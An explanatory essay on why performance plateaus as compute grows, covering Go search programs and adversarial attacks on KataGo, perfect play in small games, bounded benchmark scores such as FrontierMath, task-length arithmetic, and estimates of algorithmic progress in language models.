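This also suggests how extra simulations can make a choice worse. Suppose the best move wins 50% of playouts on average and a worse one wins 51%. With 1,000 playouts of each move, the better move would still come out ahead by chance about a third of the time. With 30,000, that would happen less than 1% of the time. MoGo's case must be more complicated, since it started at 100%. Its built-in preferences probably steered it towards sensible moves at first, and the playout results later outweighed them.

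Bourki and colleagues tried several fixes. Removing RAVE, a shortcut that gives a move credit for wins in which the player made it later in the game, didn't stop the mistakes. They then added a solver that works out who wins the race. In a second position, where Black needed to play in the race, using the solver's results to guide the search raised the share of good moves from 32% to 79%. In the position where Black had already won, this didn't help, and the share was 51% at 30,000 simulations. Discarding every playout that contradicted the solver's result reduced it to zero. The solver determined who would win but not how many moves the winner could play elsewhere and still win. No version with a solver scored more than 50% against the ordinary MoGo.

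Huang and Müller's *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (2013) reported similar tests on ten leading programs, with 1,000 to 128,000 playouts per move. One set had 33 positions with a seki, a standoff in which neither player can attack without losing stones. Zen and Steenvreter, which used a lot of Go knowledge in their playouts, solved all 33 at their best. Fuego, which had no knowledge of seki in its playouts, failed about half. Only Aya gained much from more playouts, going from 27 solved positions to 32.

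Their other test uses positions where White is winning and has two groups that a competent player would save but that often die in playouts. If each fight ends correctly in 60% of playouts, White saves both groups in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the program rates a won game as a probable loss. In a 2010 game, Fuego estimated its chances at close to 50% for thirty moves after its professional opponent had in effect won. Huang and Müller used 15 positions like this and counted an answer as correct if the program gave Black, the losing side, at most a 30% chance. Fuego got none right, even with 128,000 playouts, while Zen, which uses slow and well-informed playouts, solved most.

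Most of the programs did much better on modified versions of each position in which one of the two groups was completely safe, often because the tree was deep enough to settle a single fight. With two fights, the moves in one can come between the moves in the other, so the tree has to cover far more combinations before it stops depending on the playouts. The programs had trouble because their search could solve only one fight at a time and their playouts couldn't make up for this when there were two, not because they lacked some rule of Go.

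A plateau also appears in video games. Nelson (2016), in *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?*, ran a basic version of the search on 62 simple games, repeatedly doubling the simulations per move from 1 to 1,024. The win rate rose until about 256 simulations and then stayed at 26%. More search helped the program avoid being killed, but in most games it then ran out of time without reaching the goal. Nelson's playouts stopped after ten moves, so they may often have ended too early to reach a win. He also notes that others had found steady gains from each doubling in Hex, which suggests that the plateau depends on how well playouts suit the game.

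### Best play in the limit

This seems to conflict with Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong move goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. Later researchers found a gap in their proof of how fast this happens, but the limit itself follows from the bonus in the formula. The bonus keeps growing for any move that the search isn't trying, so the search eventually tries every line again and again. In a finite game, the tree then reaches the end of every important line, and the playouts no longer matter.

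Kocsis and Szepesvári also tested this on small artificial games. Playouts without a tree levelled off at a substantial rate of wrong moves, whereas UCT's error rate went to zero. The number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves per turn and D is the length of the game. Go has about 250 moves per turn and lasts about 150 turns, so the same rule would give 250⁷⁵, or about 10¹⁸⁰ simulations, which is far too many to ever run.

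In the worst case, UCT is even slower. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives the example of a chain of D decisions. If D is 10, stopping immediately gives a reward of 0.9, stopping one step later gives 0.8, and so on down to zero. Only continuing to the end gives 1. Each step along the right path looks worse than the one before, so UCT keeps returning to the early exits. The number of simulations it needs to find the end grows as a tower of exponentials (e to the power of e to the power of e, and so on) whose height increases with D. A tower of only four e's has more than 1.6 million digits. Orseau and Munos corrected an oversight in the original proof in 2024.

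Real Go positions aren't built to be that misleading, so Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, looked at whether more search could worsen decisions in artificial two-player games that don't hide a single good line. When every inferior move in a winning position lost the game, UCT made worse decisions with more search at every setting they tried. When only half of the inferior moves lost, this almost never happened. They didn't test whether it happens in real games, but MoGo's fall from 100% to 58% in the capturing race looks much the same.

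Monte Carlo tree search therefore has no true ceiling in Go below perfect play, which it would reach with unlimited simulations. In practice, the programs of 2010 plateaued in certain kinds of position, where a program could lose to the same trick even with a computer cluster twice the size. These positions came up often enough to hold back the programs' overall strength.

### From playouts to neural networks

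Progress came from better estimates at the edge of the tree. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo, which kept the tree but added two kinds of neural network. A policy network suggests likely moves, so the search wastes less time on bad ones. The team trained it on human games and then by self-play. A value network estimates the chance of winning from a position without playing the game out. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a playout.

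On a single machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips (GPUs), AlphaGo had a rating of 2,890, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone, the strongest of the older programs in the same tests. Its rating fell to 2,416 with playouts alone and to 2,177 with the value network alone. Combining the two probably worked better because playouts and the network tend to be wrong about different things.

AlphaGo also had diminishing returns to hardware. It gained 557 points going from one GPU to two, 112 from two to four, and 40 from four to eight. A version spread over many machines was rated 3,140 with 176 GPUs and 3,168 with 280. Someone with only these figures could reasonably have guessed that the rating would level off not far above 3,200.

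The next versions were rated far higher. Silver and colleagues published these ratings in *Mastering the Game of Go Without Human Knowledge* (2017). TPUs are chips Google designed for neural networks, so TPU and GPU counts aren't directly comparable.

| Version | How it evaluated positions | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Value network and playouts | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
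| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Value network and playouts | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Better network and playouts | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Network only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Network only | | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero uses one network for both jobs and no playouts. It started from random play and learned only from games against itself. In each position, the search usually finds a better move than the network alone would suggest. Training then adjusts the network to predict the move the search chose and the winner of the game. The improved network makes the next searches better, and the cycle repeats. Jones's Hex players learned the same way, through AlphaZero, a later version for several games.

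A hand-written playout policy has the same bias however long the program searches. A network's errors can shrink with more training, so this design gave compute a second way to improve play. After 40 days of training and 29 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero's network without any search was within 90 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 GPUs. Much of the compute had therefore moved from playing to training.

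Removing playouts doesn't seem to have been the decisive step. AlphaGo Master still used them, but was rated more than 1,100 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee while using a twelfth as many TPUs. Most of that gain must have come from its better network and the way it was trained.

### Blind spots that remain

Learned evaluation can be biased too. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which combines tree search with a network trained by self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack in which KataGo's stones end up in a large ring around a small enemy group. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and could still win when KataGo searched 10 million. The attacker otherwise plays badly, and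 amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers learned to use the attack by hand against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The new networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against them and also tried two other defences:

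- Against a KataGo network from May 2024, the newest they tested, an attacker that aimed for a larger ring won 56% of games. KataGo was searching 65,536 positions per move, about a thousand times as many as it needs to play at a superhuman level.
- They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move, after training with about a quarter as much compute as the defender.
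- They replaced the type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. An attacker beat it in 78% of games, again at 65,536.

More search stopped some of the attacks. One new attacker won 81% of games when the nine-round version of KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Other attacks kept working at every level of search the team tried. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that only plays opponents like itself may never have to learn how to judge these rings. Ordinary ratings don't reveal this weakness, because normal opponents don't look for it.

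## Perfect play and bounded scores: limits set by the task and by the measure

The Go programs of 2010 gained less and less from extra search while professionals were still beating them, so better play was clearly possible. A flat curve is harder to interpret when a program already beats every opponent it meets. Its method may have reached its limit, or it may already play as well as the game allows, and its results against weaker players look the same in both cases. Testing the program against an opponent that never makes a mistake can show which explanation is right, and such opponents exist for a few small games.

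### Perfect play in Hex

MoHex, a program that plays Hex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones therefore used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and set MoHex's rating to zero, so that a player's rating shows how far it is from perfect play. His networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training and used about 700 million games to rate them.

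Hex has no draws, and the first player can always force a win. Jones's players took turns starting, so two perfect players would each win one of every two games and have the same rating. His best networks were level with MoHex on every board in matches of 128 games.

For each board, Jones plotted the best rating that any network had reached with a given amount of training compute. The curve starts flat at the level of random play, rises by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, and goes flat again at zero. The constants of his fitted curve give these figures:

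| Board | Training compute for perfect play | Rating of random play |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | about 10¹¹ operations | −240 |
| 5×5 | about 7 × 10¹² | −780 |
| 7×7 | about 3 × 10¹⁴ | −1,320 |
| 9×9 | about 2 × 10¹⁶ | −1,860 |

Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about 7, so the 9×9 board needs roughly 120,000 times as much as the 3×3 board. Jones writes that each step also widens the gap between random and perfect play by 500 points, but his fitted constants give 270, which agrees with the total of about 2,000 points he mentions for the 9×9 board.

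The limit therefore depends on how hard the problem is. A budget just large enough for perfect play on the 7×7 board leaves a player about 860 points short of it on the 9×9 board. Someone who had tested only on 7×7 would have seen progress stop, although the same method could still benefit from more compute on a larger board. Jones also found that curves fitted to the small boards predicted the results for larger ones well. If the factor of 7 held, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much compute as the 9×9 board. But MoHex can't play perfectly on a 13×13 board, so it couldn't be used to confirm that a network had reached perfect play.

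All these players searched 64 positions per move. Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 position to 512 and found that ten times the training compute made up for searching about one-fifteenth as many positions. A player with ten times the training could search about 4 positions per move instead of 64 and play equally well. This surprised him, because he had expected extra compute to help much more during play than during training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position. Both kinds of compute can improve a player only up to perfect play.

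### Connect Four and Pentago

In Connect Four, players drop discs into an upright grid and try to get four in a row. In Pentago, they try to get five in a row and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. For *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero networks of different sizes on both games, repeating each training run six times. They compared the Connect Four networks with a perfect solver. For Pentago they used a nearly perfect opponent, their best network with ten times the usual search and a four-terabyte database of the best moves for the early game.

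The researchers first trained every network for 10,000 steps, so that size would matter more than the length of training. Ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of network size, and the trend in Connect Four broke only when the networks came within 10 points of the solver. Small networks thus had a ceiling well below perfect play, and making them larger raised that ceiling until there was no room left to improve.

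The ratings also rose with training compute, by about 220 points per tenfold increase in both games, less than half the rate in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but they suggest that the gap may come from differences between the games or from Jones making his networks deeper as well as wider.

In both games, the gain per tenfold increase stayed about the same almost until perfect play, so a forecaster who saw only the middle of the Connect Four curve would have had no warning that it was about to flatten. Chess engines' gains have been shrinking for a long time, but no one has found the ceiling. Whether gains are shrinking is therefore a poor guide to how close a ceiling is.

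Even games against a perfect opponent don't always give a usable rating. The weakest Connect Four network was rated almost 1,200 points below the solver, so it should win about one game in a thousand. Several networks never won, which made their ratings minus infinity. Neumann and Gros therefore added deliberately weakened solvers, and ratings again rose steadily with network size. They also tested how well the networks predicted the solver's evaluations of positions. The error on that test was a poor guide to how playing strength scales, although both are supposed to measure skill at the same game.

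### Win rates and playing strength

A measure can also flatten a curve by itself. If a score has an upper limit and never falls as compute increases, the gain per doubling of compute must eventually shrink toward zero, whatever happens to the underlying skill. For example, a system that scores 90% on a test can gain at most ten more points, however many times its compute doubles.

A closely related measure of the same skill may have no such limit, as with win rates and Elo ratings. Another example from Fogelson and colleagues is Bradley–Terry strength, a number γ for each player such that player 1 beats player 2 with probability

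γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

This works like a lottery in which each player holds γ tickets and a single draw decides the game. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, 400 · log₁₀(γ). In the toy model that Jones describes, strength is proportional to compute. A player with more and more compute would then do as follows against an opponent that stays the same:

| Compute relative to the opponent | Strength relative to the opponent | Elo lead | Win rate |
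|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10× | 10 | 400 | 90.9% |
| 100× | 100 | 800 | 99.0% |
| 1,000× | 1,000 | 1,200 | 99.9% |

All three measures are based on the same games, but the win rate is levelling off, the Elo lead is rising steadily and the strength is growing faster and faster.

The right measure depends on what someone wants from the program. A chess engine on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so a better engine is of little use for beating people, though it is more useful in engine tournaments.

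However, a skill can stop improving even when it is measured on a scale without a maximum. Jones measured his players in Elo points, and they still stopped improving at perfect play. A rough way to tell the two kinds of limit apart is to measure performance on an unbounded scale, where improvement should reappear unless the task has nothing left to gain.

### Accuracy and the number of nines

Test scores can also be converted to an unbounded scale. Engineers often describe reliability by its number of nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. If ε is the error rate, the number of nines is log₁₀(1/ε). Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.9 percentage points to a test score but one nine to the reliability.

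Fogelson and colleagues derive a link between nines and compute from the way language models produce text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. Suppose a correct answer needs T tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability e^(−L). Here L is the part of its loss that more compute can remove.
2. If the tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability e^(−LT). When L is small, the error rate ε is therefore about LT.
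3. In language models, this part of the loss falls roughly as a power of training compute, L = A · C^(−α), where A and α are constants.
4. Combining these gives log₁₀(1/ε) ≈ α · log₁₀(C) − log₁₀(AT).

The number of nines therefore rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, even though accuracy levels off, but the rise may be very slow. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, each further nine would take about 3 million times as much, so a developer might never be able to afford the next one even though there is no ceiling.

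The result also assumes that the error rate can fall to zero. If 1% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 99%, and its measured reliability stops at two nines.

### Task length

Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use AI agents to write code. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible, so her measure can't go above 100%. The second wants the agent to complete the longest task it can with tolerable reliability, and task length has no obvious maximum.

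The link between the two is a short calculation, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent fails each step with probability ε, and a single failure ruins the task. If each step is independent of the others, the agent completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to some required success rate q and solving for n gives

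n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

The approximation is good when ε is small.

| Error per step | Accuracy per step | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Cutting the error per step from 1% to 0.5% raises accuracy per step by half a percentage point but doubles the task length. Across the whole table, accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, while task length rises a hundredfold. If the error falls as a power of compute, task length grows as a power of compute.

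As with the nines, this continues only while the error keeps falling. If a model failed 0.2% of steps no matter how much compute it had, its task length at 50% success would never exceed 346 steps.

### When the steps are not independent

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of failing, regardless of what happened before, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a very simple task. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan of its own.

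All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. Its error rate over those 15 turns must have averaged about 4.5%, so its accuracy must have dropped after the first turn.

Models may get worse over many turns because the text in front of them gets longer, or because seeing their own mistakes leads them to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with an entirely correct record, the models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length did matter. The more errors the record contained, the worse they did. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the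 record was correct, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose.

When errors lead to further errors, the formula overestimates how long a task the model can complete, and a better score on the first step may bring a smaller gain in length than the formula predicts. Errors don't inevitably lead to more errors, though. Versions of the Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the record contained. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be because these versions were trained differently, or because they no longer see their reasoning from earlier turns.

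Self-correction, by contrast, lets an agent complete longer tasks. If the agent finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to a tenth and it can complete tasks about ten times as long. A long task may then be easier than the formula suggests, at least where mistakes are easy to notice and undo.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the steps were independent, the accuracies per step would be about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. All three models would get nearly full marks on a test of single additions, even though the lengths of the longest sums they could do differed by up to a factor of 18.

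Realistic tasks seem to fit the formula less well. The formula implies that tasks a system completes 50% of the time should be 3.1 times as long as those it completes 80% of the time, whatever its error rate. Fogelson and colleagues cite a ratio of about 5 from METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task AI systems can complete. METR measures length in human working time rather than steps, so the comparison is only approximate. The higher ratio would make sense if some tasks are much harder than others of the same length.

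### Shrinking leads and the log log C condition

As the first section explained, a developer whose compute grows faster than a rival's eventually loses its lead on a curve that levels off, but not on one that grows as log log C, where C is compute. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the lead disappears and "mighty" if some of it remains. For unbounded measures with regular enough growth, the dividing line between the two is log log C.

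This happens because developers' compute tends to grow exponentially. Suppose one developer's compute after t years is aᵗ and the other's is bᵗ. Taking the logarithm once gives t · ln a and t · ln b. The difference between these grows every year, but their ratio stays the same. Taking the logarithm again turns the fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so on a measure that grows like log log C, the lead settles at a constant. On a measure that grows more slowly still, the lead shrinks toward zero.

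A lead can vanish even when the measure has no ceiling. The square root of log log C, for example, grows too slowly to preserve a lead, but it passes any level with enough compute. A lead that lasts forever does rule out a ceiling, because a ceiling would have removed the lead.

Nobody can observe forever, of course, and the theorem only describes what happens in the limit on a curve whose shape is already known.

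### How FrontierMath Tier 4 filled up

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Professional mathematicians wrote 50 research-level problems for its hardest part, Tier 4. Some can take experts weeks to solve. Every problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, and a model gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

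Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the early record on the test as 13%, held by GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI later reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On 12 September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra had solved the one remaining unsolved problem and that Epoch AI now considered the test saturated.

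The jump from 38% to 75% and more is not all improvement, because the test changed in between. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If the old version marked correct answers to all 19 as wrong, no model could have scored more than 62% on it. Some of the faults may not have had that effect, but the highest possible score may still have been well below 100%.

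OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. This access doesn't seem to explain its early scores, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

Scores had earlier appeared to reach a limit well below 100%. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved only 46% of the problems, and just one of those problems had not been solved in any other run. More attempts with the same models seemed to add few new solutions. Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Some of the difference may again come from the corrected problems, but the earlier limit seems to have been due mostly to the models of the time, unlike the limit at 100%, which no future model can pass.

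Once models get full marks on a test, it can't show whether their ability is still growing. Suppose two models take a test of 43 equally hard problems, and the first gets 2% of such problems wrong while the second gets 0.2% wrong. The first would get full marks about 42% of the time and the second about 92% of the time, so one sitting could easily give them the same score. By the task-length formula, the second could complete tasks ten times as long.

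The usual response is to write a harder test. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes this happening repeatedly in mathematics. About five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of school problems, while children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. In 2023, the company's best model solved the same problems easily. Testers moved on to the SAT (the American university entrance exam) and then to high-school competitions.

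After Tier 4, Epoch AI turned to problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 solved none.

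The new test's measure has its limit at the other end of the scale, at 0%. Claude Fable 5 was 13 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, but both score 0% here, so the test can't show which is better. Scores also depend on the budget and on the requirement to write proofs in Lean. An 18-page proof for an earlier Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. With larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more of the 68 problems in further attempts that don't count towards the official score. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run, and most of the problems remained unsolved.

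## Three ways a new algorithm can change a scaling curve

A harder test can reveal progress that an easy one hides, but a method that has stopped improving needs replacing. A new method can change the scaling curve in three ways. Take the levelling-off curve from the first section, with performance P and compute C:

P = K · (1 − (C/C₀)^−α)

K is the ceiling, C₀ is the amount of compute at which the method starts to work, and α sets how quickly extra compute closes the remaining distance to K. A new algorithm can change each of these numbers.

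- Shifting the curve means dividing C₀ by a constant k. The new method then does with C what the old one did with k · C, so it saves the same share of compute at every level of performance.
- Steepening the curve means raising α, so that the advantage grows with scale. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the old method needs 10 times as much compute to match the new one at 100 · C₀, and 100 times as much at 10,000 · C₀.
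- Raising the ceiling means raising K. Above the old K, no amount of compute lets the old method catch up.

Only a higher ceiling removes a method limit, because a shifted or steeper curve still levels off at the same K. But a shifted or steeper curve can end a practical plateau by making the next gain possible with the compute available. None of the three changes removes a task limit.

Go programs that relied on playouts alone had a ceiling below perfect play, and adding a search tree raised it. Stockfish 17's advantage over version 14, measured in compute, grew as the games got longer, so version 17's curve was steeper over the range tested. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, quotes an example of a plain shift from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In his example, an improvement halves the cost of scoring 40% on a coding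 task, from $10 million to $5 million, and also halves the cost of scoring 60%, from $100 million to $50 million.

### Two invented methods

Suppose that methods X and Y take the same test, with these made-up scores:

X = 0.5 · C / (C + 1,000)

Y = 0.6 · C / (C + 4,000)

Y has the higher ceiling, 0.6 to X's 0.5, but improves more slowly at first. With 1,000 units of compute, X scores 0.25 and Y scores 0.12. X stays ahead until 14,000 units, where both score about 0.467, and Y leads beyond that.

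For a score s below 0.5, Y's compute multiplier (the compute X needs divided by the compute Y needs) is (0.6 − s) / (4 · (0.5 − s)).

| Score | Compute X needs | Compute Y needs | Y's compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 0.375 |
| 0.40 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.467 | 14,000 | 14,000 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 49,000 | 17,818 | 2.75 |
| 0.499 | 499,000 | 19,762 | 25.25 |
| 0.50 | no amount is enough | 20,000 | no finite value |
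| 0.55 | no amount is enough | 44,000 | no finite value |

How much better Y is than X depends on the target score. Y needs more than twice as much compute as X to reach 0.30, but only about 1/25 as much to reach 0.499.

A small trial could also lead a developer to pick the wrong method. With 10,000 units, X scores 0.455 and Y scores 0.429, so a developer who tested both at that scale would probably drop Y. But with a million units, Y would score 0.598 and X just under 0.5.

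Something similar happens with real systems. Leela Chess Zero's poor results on slow machines are one example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small language models, but the benefit shrank with scale, and eventually unfiltered data worked better. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

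### Effective compute

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a new algorithm is three times as efficient as the old one, a developer who uses it with 100 units of compute has 300 units of effective compute. This measure works well for a shift, where the multiplier is the same at every amount of compute.

A constant multiplier fails when Y can score above X's ceiling. Suppose someone measures Y's multiplier as 2.75 at a score of 0.49 and assumes it holds at every scale. They would predict that Y with a million units of compute matches X with 2.75 million, which scores 0.4998. Y actually scores 0.598. A larger multiplier wouldn't fix the prediction, because X can't reach 0.5 with any amount of compute.

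Forecasters still use effective compute as a common unit for gains from algorithms and hardware. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, for example, converts each tenfold increase into a fixed gain in the number, speed and skill of AI workers. Such a conversion assumes that a tenfold gain from algorithms has the same effect as one from hardware.

Even without a ceiling, the multiplier can depend heavily on the level of performance at which it is measured. Hernandez and Brown found that between 2012 and 2019 the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that this method can give rates of progress that differ by about a factor of ten, depending on the target accuracy. An old model can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better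 algorithms seem to matter little. But it might need "arbitrary amounts of compute" to reach a hard target, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

### The estimate of 22,000×

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted the formula

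loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Here N_eff and D_eff are the effective number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) and the effective amount of training data. Each is the real quantity, N or D, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year. Training takes about 6 · N · D operations, so effective compute is real compute times the product of the two factors. That product depends on the date but not on the size of the model, so all progress appears in the formula as a shift.

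By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, compute efficiency rose about 22,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years.

Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. Their data contain no gain even half that size, and they warn that some innovations may help only large models. They also tried formulas in which the exponents α and β change over time, which allows the curve to become steeper. These fitted about as well as the main formula, so the data weren't good enough to show whether the curve had shifted or steepened.

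### Retraining old and new models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new algorithms on the same web text and compared how much compute each needed.

Most modern language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which the model can draw directly on any earlier token in its input. The team took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from changing where the network rescales its internal values. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave 1.67×. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies) gave 1.17×. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made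 less than a 5% difference.

These gains overlap. When the team reversed four of the changes together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate estimates gives 3.55. The full modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and one further design change brings the total to about 76×, which leaves nearly all of the 22,000× unaccounted for at this scale.

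The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer, and fitted a curve to each:

transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^−0.093

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^−0.067

The constant 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove on this text. A transformer without the improvements made after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so those improvements mostly shift the curve. The LSTM's exponent is much smaller. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's multiplier grows roughly as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so the multiplier nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. The multiplier was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves gives a multiplier of about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

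Changing the balance between model size and training data also helps large models more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on bigger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model and concluded that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

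Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this switch from a published formula for loss, without training new models. The newer advice reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at their estimate of the typical compute for a notable model in 2023 (1.3 × 10²²), and about 18 at 10²⁴. The older advice doesn't lower the ceiling in this formula, because the amount of data still grows without limit. But it roughly halves the long-run exponent, so loss falls more slowly as compute grows.

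At the 2023 level, the gains over an LSTM are as follows. Multipliers combine by multiplication, so the shares use their logarithms.

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the gain | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% | Steeper |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% | Steeper |
| Other changes | 2.6× | 12% | Shift |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% | |

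By this estimate, 88% of the gain depends on scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, errors in their exponents or many small innovations could explain the difference.

### Why algorithms and compute can't be credited separately

Suppose a developer switches to a new algorithm and also increases compute 10,000-fold. To match the new algorithm's performance, the old one would need 10 times as much compute at the old budget and 100 times as much at the new budget. Effective compute, measured in terms of the old algorithm, then rises by a factor of 10,000 × 100, or one million.

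If the developer switches algorithms first, the algorithm gets credit for a factor of 10 and the extra compute for a factor of 100,000. If the developer adds the compute first, the compute gets credit for a factor of 10,000 and the algorithm for a factor of 100. The algorithm's share, again counted in logarithms, is one sixth in the first order and one third in the second. The difference is a factor of 10 that needed both changes, and no measurement can show which change it belongs to.

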